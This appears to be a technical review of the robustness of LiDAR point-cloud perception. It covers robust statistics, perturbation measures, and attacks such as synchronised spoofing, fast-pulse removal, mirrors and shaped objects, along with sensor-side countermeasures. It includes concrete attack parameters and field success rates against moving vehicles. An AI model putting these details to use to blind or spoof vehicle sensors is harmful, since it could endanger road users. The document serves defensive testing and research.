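# Robustness of 3D perception to noise, outliers and attack: point clouds and local shape features

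## What a 3D perception system receives and how it can be corrupted

Three-dimensional (3D) perception is the part of a robot or an automated vehicle that works out the shape of the surroundings and the machine's place in them. Its usual input is a point cloud, a set of 3D positions on the surfaces around the sensor, in no fixed order. Many machines use LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, to get the point cloud. A perception system is robust if its output stays close to the truth when part of the input is wrong. The input can be wrong because the electronics jitter, a laser beam clips the edge of a tree, or somebody interferes on purpose.

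Two research traditions are relevant to this problem. Robust statistics, which dates from the 1960s, is the study of estimates that stay usable when some of the data are bad. The other tradition is the study of adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has altered to make a trained model err. Naderi and Bajić (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, trace this study to work on image classifiers in 2013. The two traditions define "robust" differently, and a claim from one seldom applies unchanged to the other.

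### From laser pulses to a pose or a label

A LiDAR pulse that returns after 66.7 nanoseconds has travelled 20 m, so the surface that reflected it is 10 m away. The sensor also records the beam's direction, and the range and two angles fix one point in space. *Characterizing Lidar Range-Measurement Ambiguity due to Multiple Returns* (Rife and Li, 2026) analysed recordings from two spinning LiDARs. One, an Ouster OS1, samples 64 elevation angles and 1,024 azimuth angles per rotation, so a single scan holds up to 65,536 points. It completes ten rotations a second.

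At that spacing, adjacent points on a wall lie about 6 cm apart horizontally at 10 m and 31 cm apart at 50 m. This spacing affects the next steps, which work on a point's neighbourhood, the points near it that the software picks by a fixed radius or as the k nearest. A neighbourhood with a radius of 20 cm holds roughly two dozen points on the wall at 10 m, but only the point itself at 50 m.

The software estimates a surface normal for each neighbourhood, the direction perpendicular to the surface, typically by fitting a small plane. It then condenses the neighbourhood's shape into a local descriptor, a vector of numbers that should be nearly the same when the sensor scans the same spot from another position. Two points from different scans form a match if their descriptors are similar. A solver uses the matches to compute the pose, here the rotation and shift that align one scan with the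 other. This whole process is called registration. A vehicle can estimate its movement and location by registering each scan to the previous one or to a stored map.

Some methods, such as iterative closest point (ICP), register scans without descriptors. ICP pairs every point with the nearest point in the other scan, solves for the pose, and repeats. *FlashReg* (2026) notes that ICP needs a good initial pose, while descriptor matching needs none but produces many wrong matches when the scans are noisy or overlap little. Robust pose estimators are designed to handle those wrong matches.

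A vehicle also needs to identify what is in the scan, so the points also go into a neural network that outputs a label for an object or a box around it. PointNet, a common target in the attack literature, applies the same small function to every point to compute a list of feature values, then keeps only the largest value of each feature across the whole cloud. This step, called max pooling, makes the output independent of the order of the points, and it means that only some of them, the critical points, influence the output. For example, if one feature has the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 on three points, the pooled value is 0.7. Deleting the point with 0.4 leaves the pooled value unchanged, deleting the point with 0.7 lowers it to 0.4, and adding a point with the value 3 raises it to 3.

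In *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, an early study of attacks on networks that take point clouds directly, Xiang, Qi and Li (2018) credit max pooling with part of PointNet's resistance to damage. Their attacks use critical points as starting positions for the false points. Both are consistent with the toy numbers above, where most deletions change nothing but one well-placed addition changes a lot.

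On the geometric route, a bad point does harm through the neighbourhoods that include it. A false point 10 cm in front of the near wall lies within 20 cm of more than a dozen true points, so it enters all their neighbourhoods and can tilt all their normals.

### Noise, outliers and chosen errors

Noise is small error on nearly every point. Rife and Li measured it by comparing readings from the same beam over successive rotations while the sensor stood still. On a flat wall, 30 readings had a standard deviation of 2 cm, which corresponds to about 0.13 nanoseconds of timing error. On a retroreflective sign, measured with a different sensor, it was 0.8 cm. *ICET Online Accuracy Characterization for Geometry-Based Laser Scan Matching* (2023) lists the sources of such noise: the range-measurement circuitry, the encoders that measure the sensor's rotation, and surface roughness under a moving beam.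 Noise can also be biased. *Lidar Measurement Bias Estimation via Return Waveform Modelling* (2018) reviews experiments in which a target appears farther away as the beam strikes it at a shallower angle, an error that averaging does not remove.

An outlier is a measurement that lies farther from the true surface than small noise would explain. Ordinary scenes produce many outliers without an attack. A LiDAR beam has width, which *ICET Online Accuracy Characterization for Geometry-Based Laser Scan Matching* gives as 8 cm at a range of 25 m for the Velodyne VLP-16. Where the beam hits two surfaces, the sensor may report either. Rife and Li examined 30 readings from a beam aimed at a window in an Oxford courtyard and found three on the glass, at about 11.2 m, and 27 apparently in the room behind it. In a Virginia parking lot, two beams through trees gave returns as much as 2 m and 1.5 m apart.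 Some beams gave no return on some rotations, which leaves holes. Missing parts also count as outliers here, because a hole where there should be a surface is as gross an error as a point in mid-air.

Rife and Li warn that returns from an unexpected surface can bias scan matching, including ICP. Their evidence is ten beams picked as examples, so it shows that these errors occur on real sensors and roughly how large they get, but not how often they occur on a road.

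An adversarial perturbation is a change made to the input deliberately to cause an error. The individual changes may be no larger than noise. Xiang and colleagues sampled clouds of 1,024 points from computer models of objects such as tables, bottles and aircraft, and scaled each cloud into a ball of radius 1. They searched for the smallest shift of the points that made PointNet output a wrong class of their choosing. The attack succeeded on all 2,250 pairs of object and target class. The average total shift, measured by the L2 norm, was 0.3032, or about 0.0095 per point if every point moves equally far. On a car-sized object with a radius of 2.5 m, that would be 2.4 cm per point, which is about as much scatter as the bare wall in Oxford showed.

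Errors that small can have a large effect because they all push the network's score in the same direction. To a first approximation, the change in the score is the dot product of the shift and the score's gradient. A cloud of 1,024 points has 3,072 coordinates, so a random shift of total length 0.32 typically has a component of only 0.32/√3072, or about 0.006, along the direction that changes the score fastest. An attacker who can compute the gradient can put the whole 0.32 along that direction, about 55 times as much. This factor is only a rough guide because networks are not linear, but it explains why a test with random jitter is poor evidence of how a network will handle an attack. *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* (2019) reports that PointNet and its successor PointNet++, which had a record of tolerating random perturbation and varying density,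 did very poorly against chosen shifts that preserved the overall shape.

That record looks weaker once the random errors resemble those of a real sensor. *ModelNet40-E* (Alonso, Li and Li, 2025) describes a test set in which the noise at range r has a spread of (a + b·r)(1 + c(1 − cos θ)), where θ is the angle between the beam and the surface normal. The test set also adds a bias of k(1 − cos θ) and moves a small share of the points to random positions. With mid-range values from the heaviest setting (a = 0.010, b = 0.003, c = 3), a surface at range 2, tilted by 60 degrees, has a noise spread of 0.016 × 2.5 = 0.04, where the box around the object is 1 wide. PointNet's accuracy fell from 88.9% on clean clouds to 65.1% at the lightest setting and 33.8% at the heaviest. The networks had trained only on clean clouds, and the test mixes noise, bias and outliers, so the drop can't be attributed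 to a single cause. Given how max pooling works, the stray points are a plausible cause, since even the lightest setting misplaces around one point in a hundred.

### The breakdown point

Averaging reduces noise, but a single outlier can make the mean badly wrong. The mean of 25 independent readings, each with a standard deviation of 2 cm, has a standard deviation of 0.4 cm. But if five range readings to the same wall are 9.9, 10.0, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 m, their mean is 10.04 m and their median, the middle value, is 10.0 m. If the 10.2 m reading is replaced by 1000 m, the mean becomes 208 m, while the median stays at 10.0 m.

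The breakdown point quantifies this difference as the smallest fraction of bad data that can drive an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, give the finite-sample version as k/n, where n is the number of measurements and k is the smallest number that must be replaced with arbitrary values for the estimate to move without limit. For the mean, k is 1, so the breakdown point is 1/n, which is 20% for five ranges and shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. For the median, it is ⌊(n+1)/2⌋/n, where the brackets mean rounding down, or 60% for five ranges. The median stays within the range of the good readings after two replacements, but a third can move it without limit.

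The breakdown point depends on whether false readings replace the true ones or are added to them. *Non-asymptotic robustness analysis of regression depth median* (2020) gives the breakdown point for added readings as one half for the median and 1/(n+1) for the mean. With the five ranges, five added false readings break the median, and one breaks the mean. Some textbooks instead define the breakdown point as the largest fraction that an estimate withstands, which is 2/5 for the same median when readings are replaced. Published figures are therefore comparable only if they follow the same convention.

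A high breakdown point guarantees only that the error is bounded, and a bounded error can still matter. Replacing 9.9 and one of the 10.0s with 1000 moves the median to 10.2 m, which is 20 cm off even though the median has not broken down. The guarantee no longer holds when most of the data are bad. The median of the 30 readings through the Oxford window is a point inside the room, because 27 of them missed the glass.

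Breakdown points are also harder to define for pose estimation, because Davies and Gather's definition requires that errors can grow without limit. A translation can be wrong by any number of metres, but a rotation can be wrong by at most 180 degrees, and the error in a surface normal is also bounded because a normal is a direction. A breakdown point for these bounded quantities needs another meaning of "arbitrarily far", and anyone who reports one for a full pose should explain how they handled the rotation.

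### Why a remedy for one kind fails on another

The median does not correct an error that all the data share. Adding 0.3 m to each of the five ranges raises the mean to 10.34 m and the median to 10.3 m. *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions* (Pittas and Pensia, 2024) analyzes this case formally. If an adversary may move every point, but by no more than ρ on average in any direction, the mean is off by at most a constant times ρ. No method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor, since all the points might have moved by ρ in the same direction. The mean is therefore a good choice when the points have all shifted slightly, but a few gross outliers can make it very inaccurate.

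Estimation is harder when outliers and small shifts occur together, as they do in any real scan. Many efficient outlier-resistant estimators rely on the good data having a bounded spread, and shifts that are small on average can destroy that property. For example, if one point in 1,000 moves by 10 and the rest stay where they are, the average shift is only 0.01. Pittas and Pensia prove that one large family of estimators still works under these conditions, with additional error only on the order of ρ. Their theorem applies to estimating a mean and does not cover computing a pose from descriptor matches.

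Accidental outliers are also easier to handle than deliberately placed ones. In Huber's classical model, the adversary can only add bad points to the sample. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) contrasts this with strong contamination, in which the adversary first inspects the sample and can then remove good points as well as add bad ones. *Heavy-tailed Contamination is Easier than Adversarial Contamination* (2024) notes that even for estimating a mean in many dimensions, some estimators withstand the extreme values that a heavy-tailed distribution produces but break down when an adversary chooses the values.

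Statistical outlier removal, a common filter for point clouds, computes each point's average distance to its nearest neighbours (ten in one typical setting) and deletes points for which that distance is unusually large. This removes a stray return in mid-air, but *Adversarial Attack by Limited Point Cloud Surface Modifications* (2021) describes an attack that gets past the filter by adding points very close to the surface, where their distances to their neighbours look normal.

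### Three edits and five ways to measure them

An attack or accident can corrupt a point cloud in three ways: by shifting, adding or removing points. Any claim about robustness has to specify which of these it covers and how much of each. This limit is called the perturbation budget, and five measures of it are in common use.

The simplest measure of a change to a point cloud is the number of points changed. The total L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared distances the points moved. The L∞ norm is the largest distance that any one point moved. Papers apply this last measure differently. *AdvPC* (2019) limits each coordinate separately, so a bound of 0.05 lets a point move up to 0.05 × √3, or about 0.087, along a diagonal.

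The two norms require each point to have a known partner in the other cloud. Adding or removing points breaks this pairing, so researchers then use distances between whole sets. The Chamfer distance averages the distances from each point to the nearest point in the other cloud, and the Hausdorff distance takes the largest of them.

These measures disagree substantially, as the table below shows for a cloud of 1,024 points in a ball of radius 1. The Chamfer column averages in one direction, from the changed cloud to the original, and the Hausdorff column takes the larger value of the two directions.

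| Edit | Points changed | L2 norm | Largest shift | Chamfer | Hausdorff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift every point outward by 0.01 | 1,024 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Shift one point outward by 0.32 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.0003 | 0.32 |
| Add one point at distance 1 | 1 | undefined | undefined | 0.001 | 1 |
| Remove 100 points, leaving a hole 0.2 deep to its centre | 100 | undefined | undefined | 0 | 0.2 |
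| Let two points that lie 1 apart trade places | 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first two edits have the same L2 norm, though one is a faint blur and the other a single conspicuous stray point. The stray point, at distance 1, has a tenth of the blur's Chamfer distance but a hundred times its Hausdorff distance. The swap in the last row leaves the cloud unchanged, because a point cloud has no order, yet it has the highest L2 norm in the table.

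Differing conventions make published budgets even harder to compare. Xiang and colleagues square the distances and measure only from the changed cloud to the original. That direction is reasonable for their attacks, which never remove points, but for a removal attack the same formula gives a distance of zero however much of the object disappears. The Hausdorff formula that Naderi and Bajić print measures from the original to the changed cloud and gives zero for an added point, although their text describes the direction that would detect it. Squaring also changes the scale, turning a distance of 0.1 into 0.01. Anyone who compares two budgets should work from the formulas, because the same name can refer to different measures.

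The choice of measure also affects the attack. When Xiang and colleagues added false points, the average attack used 88 under a Hausdorff penalty and 51 under a Chamfer penalty, with more obvious outliers among the 51. Both versions always succeeded. *Eidos* (Zhang et al., 2024) likewise describes Chamfer as less effective when a cloud contains a few outliers, and Hausdorff as giving them more weight. *3D Adversarial Augmentations for Robust Out-of-Domain Predictions* (2023) reports an attack under a Chamfer limit of 30 cm that moved only a few points, but moved them far. A limit on the average distance allows this, since ten points in a cloud of 1,000 can each move 30 m if the others stay still.

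As *Adversarial shape perturbations on 3D point clouds* (2019) argues, Chamfer distance has the advantage of favouring shifts along an object's surface, which leave the shape intact, whereas L2 and similar measures penalise a shift along the surface as much as an equal shift off it. None of the five measures suits every case. A limit on the number of changed points suits an attacker who can inject a few false returns, and a limit on the largest shift suits small errors everywhere.

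Randomized smoothing can add random noise to every point to prove that a classifier's output will not change when points shift by a bounded amount. *PointGuard* (2021) notes that this proof applies only if the number of points stays the same. A classifier with such a proof may still change its output when a single point is added or removed.

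## What an attacker can do to a real LiDAR scan

Attacks on classifiers can usually move every point freely in three dimensions. A real attacker has to work through the sensor, which rules out many of those edits but allows others that are far larger. A LiDAR takes a point's direction from the outgoing beam and uses the returning light only to measure range. Someone who shines a laser into the receiver can therefore move a point nearer or farther along its beam, but not sideways. The false return usually replaces the true one, because the sensor typically keeps the strongest return. It adds a point only where the beam would otherwise have produced no return, for example when it points at the sky.

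Other attacks change what the sensor's own light hits. They require access to the scene or the sensor, and they allow different edits to the scan.

### False pulses that add points

Each nanosecond of delay in a false pulse places the point 15 cm farther away. The earliest attack, from 2015, recorded the sensor's pulses and sent them back. A relay can only add delay, so the false object can't appear closer than the attacker's device. It also always appears in the device's direction. Later attacks used synchronised spoofing to place points closer than the device. The device detects the sensor's pulses, predicts the next ones from the known scan pattern, and times its own pulses to match.

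Until recently, most of this research used a single sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) assumed that an attacker could add at most 200 false points and set the distance, altitude and azimuth of each. Faking a realistic car just ahead takes about 2,000 points, so attackers with only 200 had to find patterns that exploited a weakness in the object detector.

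In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023, presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2024), Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues tested both the 200-point limit and the attacker's assumed control on nine types of LiDAR, three first-generation and six newer. They measured how a laser could alter the point clouds, built a mathematical model from the measurements, and used it to test five object detectors and one detector design trained on five datasets.

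The limit was much too low. An attack with better optics and electronics put more than 6,000 false points into a VLP-16 scan, across more than 80 degrees, at distances up to 10 m. That is enough to reproduce the shape of a nearby car without exploiting any weakness in the detector. A defence that relies on false objects looking sparse or incomplete is therefore unsafe on this sensor.

Of the sensors they tested for injection, only the VLP-16 let them place a pattern of their choice, so the assumption about control was too generous for the others. The Velodyne VLP-32c fires two lasers at once, and a spoofing beam is too wide to hit one receiver and miss the other, so false points arrive in pairs at the same range. The newer sensors either vary the time between shots at random (timing randomisation) or mark their pulses so they can recognise their own echoes (pulse fingerprinting). Both features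 exist mainly to stop neighbouring LiDARs from interfering with each other.

The table gives the counts that Sato and colleagues measured. The last column refers to the fast-pulse attack described below. The sensors sample different numbers of points, so the counts show what is possible on each sensor but can't be used to rank them.

| Sensor | Relevant feature | False points injected | True points displaced by fast pulses |
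|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | Predictable timing | 6,523 | 5,358 |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | Two lasers fire at once | 9,711 | 8,778 |
| Livox Horizon | Random timing | 19,182 | about 19,200 |
| Robosense Helios | Random timing | 3,203 | 4,108 |
| Intel L515 | Random timing | 321 | about 206,000 |
| Ouster OS1-32 | Random timing, rarer wavelength | 28 | 28 |
| Hesai XT32 | Pulse fingerprint | 113 | 113 |

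The low count for the Ouster is weak evidence of security, because the researchers had no laser that matched its wavelength.

Even on the VLP-16 the control was imperfect. Individual points scattered by about 10 cm within a scan, and the whole pattern jumped by about 35 cm from one scan to the next. For a tester, the resulting model is the most useful part of the study. If the attacker wants a point at position x, measured from the sensor, the scan contains

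x + (e_random + e_point + e_scan) · x/|x|.

The last factor is the beam direction. The error e_point is drawn separately for each point, with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and e_scan is drawn once per scan, with a standard deviation of 35 cm. The error e_random comes from timing randomisation and is zero for a sensor without it.

These errors limit which laboratory attacks a laser can reproduce. Scaled to a car-sized object, the attack by Xiang and colleagues on PointNet shifts each point by about 2.4 cm. A laser with 10 cm of scatter along the beam and no sideways control can't reproduce these shifts. A realistic model of a laser attack allows shifts of many metres, but only along the beams, and includes the placement error.

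Timing randomisation spoils the pattern much more. In simulated scenes with a false car 0 to 14 m ahead, when there were no placement errors, the five detectors reported an object in 80% to 100% of cases. With the randomisation of the newer sensors, the averages fell to between 16% and 34%. The test was lenient to the attacker because any overlap between a detected box and the intended car counted as a success.

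The training data had a large effect that those averages don't show. The same detector design, PointPillars, detected the scrambled car in 16% of cases after training on the Waymo dataset, 90% after training on Lyft, and 100% after training on nuScenes. The Lyft and nuScenes versions reported a car from as few as ten points, so nearly any scatter of false points was enough. The randomisation errors in the model also appear to be about twice what the paper's firing intervals imply. For example, a 5-nanosecond spread on the Helios should give 0.75 m, but the model uses 1.5 m. Anyone reusing these values should also test half of each.

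### Fast pulses that erase objects

An attacker can hide an object without knowing when the sensor fires. In Sato and colleagues' high-frequency removal attack, the attacker's device sends pulses more often than the sensor does, so that every measurement in the affected area receives at least one. The attack pulse is stronger than the true echo, so the sensor calculates the range from the attack pulse's arrival time.

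The points stay in the measurement but land at random ranges along their beams, between zero and the distance that corresponds to the interval between attack pulses. If the pulses are 1 microsecond apart, that distance is 150 m. A displaced point from a pedestrian at 20 m then has a 1 in 150 chance of falling within half a metre of its true range. A pedestrian who normally produces 100 points would keep about one near the right place. The sensor discards points that fall below its minimum range or beyond its maximum range, and the rest look like noise.

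Random timing in the sensor does little to stop the attack, because the attack does not depend on predicting a schedule. Outdoors, it hid five real cars from the detector in Apollo, an open driving system, for more than ten seconds. An older removal attack moved points inside the sensor's minimum range, where the sensor deletes them. It displaced slightly more points on the VLP-16, but it required synchronisation and failed on all the newer sensors.

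In the simulations, pulse fingerprinting cut the success of removal by 63% on average compared with the VLP-16, but the success of injection by only 3%. About 100 false points got through by chance in either case, which is enough to make a detector report a car that isn't there, but displacing 100 points from a real car leaves most of it visible.

The share of points changed is a poor measure of this attack. In a full Ouster scan of 65,536 points, with the rows spread over 45 degrees, a window 20 degrees wide and 16 degrees high holds about 1,300 points, or 2%. Every point on a pedestrian in that window may be false while the scan as a whole stays well within the limits of an estimator that tolerates 30% outliers. A test should therefore displace nearly all the points in a compact window, as well as a random 2% of the scan.

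### A moving car at long range

All these measurements used short distances and stationary sensors. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), a paper on malware inside the sensor, says spoofing is hard to sustain against a moving platform because it requires precise aiming, tight timing and continuous interaction. However, *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) showed that these obstacles can be overcome, at least on a straight, flat road.

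A person drove a car carrying a LiDAR along a private road at 10 to 60 km/h, with four runs at each speed. The attacking device stood at the roadside and automatically tracked the sensor from up to 110 m away. A pedestrian stood 10 m from the device and 2 m outside the lane. The published success rates start from the point where the car was 70 m from the pedestrian, or roughly 80 m from the device.

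With the car moving at 60 km/h, the fast-pulse attack hid the pedestrian from the detector processing Livox Horizon scans in every measurement between 30 and 70 m, and in 96% of those between 20 and 30 m. The braking distance at that speed was assumed to be 20 m, excluding the driver's reaction time. The car takes three seconds to travel from 70 m to 20 m, during which a sensor running at ten scans per second completes 30. A removal that lasts this long is much harder to correct by filtering across scans than an error in a single scan.

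The study also introduced a stronger attack on fingerprinted sensors. These sensors send pairs of pulses and accept an echo only if the gap between its two pulses is correct within some tolerance. Random attack pulses match this gap by chance with a probability of roughly the tolerance divided by the interval between attack pulses. With a tolerance of 50 nanoseconds and pulses 1 microsecond apart, about 5% of measurements would accept a false pair. If the pulses arrive less than 50 nanoseconds apart, practically all would. The new attack fires pulses at a higher rate and concentrates them in the moments when the sensor scans the target, so the attacker needs to know roughly when those moments occur.

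In static tests, the attack displaced at least 96% of the points in a window 20 degrees wide on two fingerprinted sensors, while the ordinary fast-pulse attack displaced about 20% at most. The evidence from the moving car is less clear. Under attack at 60 km/h, the detector missed the pedestrian in all measurements beyond 40 m, in 87% at 30 to 40 m, and in 50% at 20 to 30 m. Without the attack, it missed the same pedestrian in 47% of measurements at 30 to 40 m, so the attack added 40 percentage points. At 20 to 30 m it missed about 51% without the attack, so the attack had no visible effect at that range.

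Injection also worked at 60 km/h, against the older VLP-32c. A false wall contained about 1,000 points on average when the car was 20 to 30 m away, and about 250 at 50 to 60 m. In separate, slower tests with driving software in control, the test vehicle hit an inflatable mock car at no more than 5 km/h, and in another run at 15 km/h it stopped for a false wall. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) applies false pulses to localization instead of object detection.

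Attackers can also target a LiDAR remotely without lasers. *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) investigates electromagnetic interference with the sensor's output, which a check on incoming light alone might not catch.

### Mirrors, shaped objects and tape

A mirror produces false points without any transmitter. A rough surface scatters laser light in many directions, including back to the sensor, but a mirror sends nearly all of it one way. If v is the direction of the incoming beam and n is the mirror's normal, the beam leaves in the direction

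v − 2(v · n)n.

Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) use this law to describe two attacks in *Seeing is Deceiving*. In the removal attack, a mirror in front of an obstacle reflects the beams towards the sky or the ground. No light returns from the obstacle, so the scan shows a gap or more distant ground in its place.

In the addition attack, the redirected beam hits another surface and returns by way of the mirror. The sensor measures the whole path but places the point along the original beam, at a range equal to the distance from sensor to mirror plus the distance from mirror to surface. If a mirror 8 m ahead turns the beam by 90 degrees onto a wall 3 m to the side, the scan shows a point 11 m straight ahead, 3 m behind the mirror. Over many beams, this produces a coherent mirror image of the wall. Ordinary windows and wet roads can create false surfaces in the same way.

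The attacker must place the mirror before the vehicle arrives and know roughly where the sensor is, but needs no access to the software. Yahia and colleagues tested mirrors outdoors with a roof-mounted Ouster OS1-128. They report that the mirrors caused false objects and emergency braking in a vehicle running the Autoware driving software.

A mirror's size limits the number of points it can change. At 10 m, a 60 cm by 40 cm panel facing the sensor covers about 3.4 by 2.3 degrees. If the beams are 0.35 degrees apart in both directions, the panel intercepts about 64 beams at 10 m and 16 at 20 m. Tilting it reduces the number further. A tester who models a small roadside mirror should therefore alter tens of points in a compact patch, with ranges calculated from the geometry, rather than thousands of points at random.

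Materials that send little light back to the sensor can also leave gaps in the scan. Yahia and colleagues describe earlier work, Shadow Hack, in which reflective mats removed LiDAR points and deceived object detectors. In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues report tests of such an attack at 1 to 14 m and claim 100% success for their defence, BB-Validator.

An attacker can also place an object in the scene with a shape chosen to fool the perception system. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021), a survey, describes an object on a vehicle's roof that hid the whole vehicle from LiDAR perception with 80% success. The returns from such an object are genuine and stay consistent as the sensor moves. The attack depends on how a particular neural network responds to the shape, so it may not work against another network. The object can add or replace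 points only where it stands, but its surface can have fine detail that a laser spoofer can't produce. The small, gradient-based shifts from the classifier literature are more plausible here, provided that they describe a surface that someone could make and the sensor could resolve.

Tape on the sensor window is the newest of these routes. Laskov (2026) reports in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* that researchers from Munich presented a "perspective-shift attack" in August 2026, in which an attacker sticks a particular tape over a LiDAR or a camera. The attacker has to touch the sensor, but both kinds are accessible from outside the car. Laskov gives no figures for the effect. If the tape bends the beams, as the attack's name suggests, it would move points sideways, which false pulses can't do. A bend of 1 degree would displace a point at 20 m by 35 cm, in every scan until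 somebody removed the tape. A tester can simulate this by rotating the points within a patch of the field of view, but would have to guess the angle until someone measures it.

### Countermeasures in the sensor

Timing randomisation helps against synchronised injection, and the 2025 study recommends newer sensors for that reason, but it doesn't protect against fast pulses. A stronger fingerprint would help with those, but it requires a longer sequence of pulses. Doubling the number of pulses doubles the average laser power, which can conflict with eye safety. Keeping the average power fixed and spreading it over more pulses shortens the sensor's range.

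*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues, October 2026) describes a chip that still sends pulses in pairs, but randomises the ratio of their strengths as well as the gap between them. The receiver accepts an echo only if both the gap and the ratio match within set tolerances. Both pulses follow the same path and weaken by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. A pair sent at strengths 5 and 3 may return at 0.05 and 0.03, but the ratio is still 1.67. Attack pulses of equal strength have a ratio of 1, so they fail the check even when their gap is right.

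With a pedestrian at 40 m, the method protected 73% of the point cloud from a fast-pulse attack, compared with 0% without it. But the researchers scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the check to the recordings afterwards, rather than on the chip during the attack. They also worked indoors and tested only the fast-pulse attack from 2024. An adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence, could vary the strength of its own pulses, and the 73% result is little evidence of how well the check would work against it. Nonaka and colleagues acknowledge that stopping an attacker who relays the sensor's own pulses would require a further defence.

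Mirrors raise a similar problem because they return the sensor's own pair with its gap and strength ratio unchanged, so the check would accept the echo. Yahia and colleagues suggest thermal imaging, light fingerprinting and comparison with other sensors as possible defences, but a fingerprint based only on the gap and strength ratio would not be enough.

Another approach recovers the true echo after the attack. A LiDAR records a full waveform, the strength of the returning light over time, then usually picks one peak and discards the rest. During a fast-pulse attack, the true echo is often still there as a weaker peak. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, April 2026) uses a neural network to find this weaker peak.

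One defence relies on the fact that many modern LiDARs record waveforms from several receivers at once. The attacker's beam covers the whole sensor, so the same attack pulses appear in all these waveforms at the same moments. True echoes arrive at different moments when the beams hit surfaces at different distances. A neural network labels each part of a waveform as background, echo or attack, deletes the attack, and takes the highest remaining peak as the true echo. Cancelling whatever the waveforms have in common did not work well, probably in part because a flat wall facing the sensor also returns several echoes at nearly the same time.

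The network was trained only on simulated attacks. In real tests it recovered 92% of the hidden vehicles when the setup was static and 73% while driving. The method requires a sensor that makes its waveforms available, which most do not. It also needs much more data per scan, 46 million values (32 rows × 1,800 columns × 800 time samples) instead of 57,600 ranges. It probably would not help if the attack saturates the receiver, since the true echo would then leave no separate peak.

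Detecting a fast-pulse attack is easier than undoing it. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* notes that jamming typically causes abrupt changes in point density, and the 2025 study by Sato and colleagues suggests checking for the attack's characteristic random pattern and then responding safely, for example by slowing down. But detection does not restore a pedestrian missing from the scan. Extra LiDARs may not either, because often only one of them scans a given area, and an attacker can aim a separate device at each.

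### Rain

Capraru, Lupu and colleagues propose a threat model for rain that covers both ghost objects and hidden obstacles, and write that earlier research largely overlooked the weather. Path length gives a rough idea of how rain affects an attack. The LiDAR's light travels 2R through the rain to reach an object at range R and return, while a pulse sent directly from an attacker's device at distance D travels only D. Rain therefore weakens the true echo more whenever D is less than 2R. If rain absorbs or scatters 10% of the light every 50 m, an echo from a car at 50 m keeps 81% of its dry-weather strength, and an attack pulse from the same distance keeps 90%. For a pedestrian at 20 m and a device at 110 m, the echo keeps 92% and the attack pulse 79%. Attack pulses are usually so much stronger than echoes that these differences may matter little in light rain.

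Rain probably has a larger effect on defences. Drops create stray points and lost returns, so an alarm based on point density needs a higher threshold in rain, which makes attacks harder to detect. The strength ratio in a two-pulse fingerprint should stay the same, since both pulses cross the same rain, but the sensor measures it less precisely when echoes are faint. Drops also add peaks to the waveforms. A tester should run the attack on rainy scans and count false alarms on rainy scans with no attack.

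### Choosing a realistic test

The table lists the edits that a tester can justify physically. Its ranges describe particular experiments and are not upper limits.

| Route | Edit produced | Access needed | Range shown | Known countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronised false pulses | Points at chosen ranges along the beams, with about 10 cm of scatter | Line of sight and a predictable scan pattern | False wall up to 60 m ahead of a car at 60 km/h | Timing randomisation, though some detectors still accept the scrambled points |
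| Fast pulses | Nearly all points in a window move to random ranges | Line of sight; also rough scan timing if the sensor has a strong fingerprint | Device up to 110 m from the car; success measured from about 80 m | Two-property fingerprint and waveform reconstruction, both at research stage; alarm and slowing down |
| Mirror | Gap, or a coherent false surface behind the mirror | Placement in the scene beforehand | Outdoor tests with a sensor on a vehicle | Comparison with other sensors, thermal imaging (both proposals) |
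| Low-return material | Gap in the scan | Placement in the scene beforehand | 1 to 14 m | BB-Validator, with 100% success claimed by Kobayashi and colleagues |
| Shaped object | Genuine points on an unusual surface | Placement in the scene or on a vehicle, and usually knowledge of the detector | Vehicle carrying the object hidden with 80% success; no distance given | Defences in the learned model |
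| Tape on the window | Probably a sideways shift within part of the view | Physical contact with the sensor | No published figure in Laskov's account | Inspection of the sensor window |

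## Computing local shape features from damaged neighbourhoods

False points in a scan can distort the normals and descriptors that registration software computes from it. The software usually chooses a neighbourhood, fits a plane to it, takes the plane's normal, sets up a local reference frame (three perpendicular axes tied to the surface) and then builds the descriptor. An error at any step carries over to the later ones. A descriptor that is wrong enough produces a false match, which can make the estimated pose less accurate.

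### How false points tilt a plane

The standard way to fit the plane is principal component analysis (PCA). It takes the centroid c of the points pᵢ and computes the scatter matrix

C = Σ (pᵢ − c)(pᵢ − c)ᵀ.

Each eigenvector of C is a direction, and its eigenvalue is the sum of the points' squared distances from the centroid along that direction. Points on a flat patch spread widely in two directions and very little in the third, so the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue is the normal. Because the distances are squared, a point three times as far from the centroid counts nine times as much.

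Suppose n true points lie evenly on a circle of radius 1 in the plane z = 0, and m false points sit at height h above its centre. The squared spread is n/2 along x, n/2 along y, and nmh²/(n + m) along z. While the z value is the smallest, the normal points straight up, which is correct. It turns by 90 degrees once

mh² > (n + m)/2.

With 20 true points and one false one, the normal turns only if h exceeds 3.24, which is 65 cm for a circle with a radius of 20 cm. A neighbourhood with a fixed radius of 1 excludes such a point, and with h limited to 1, more than 20 false points are needed to turn the normal.

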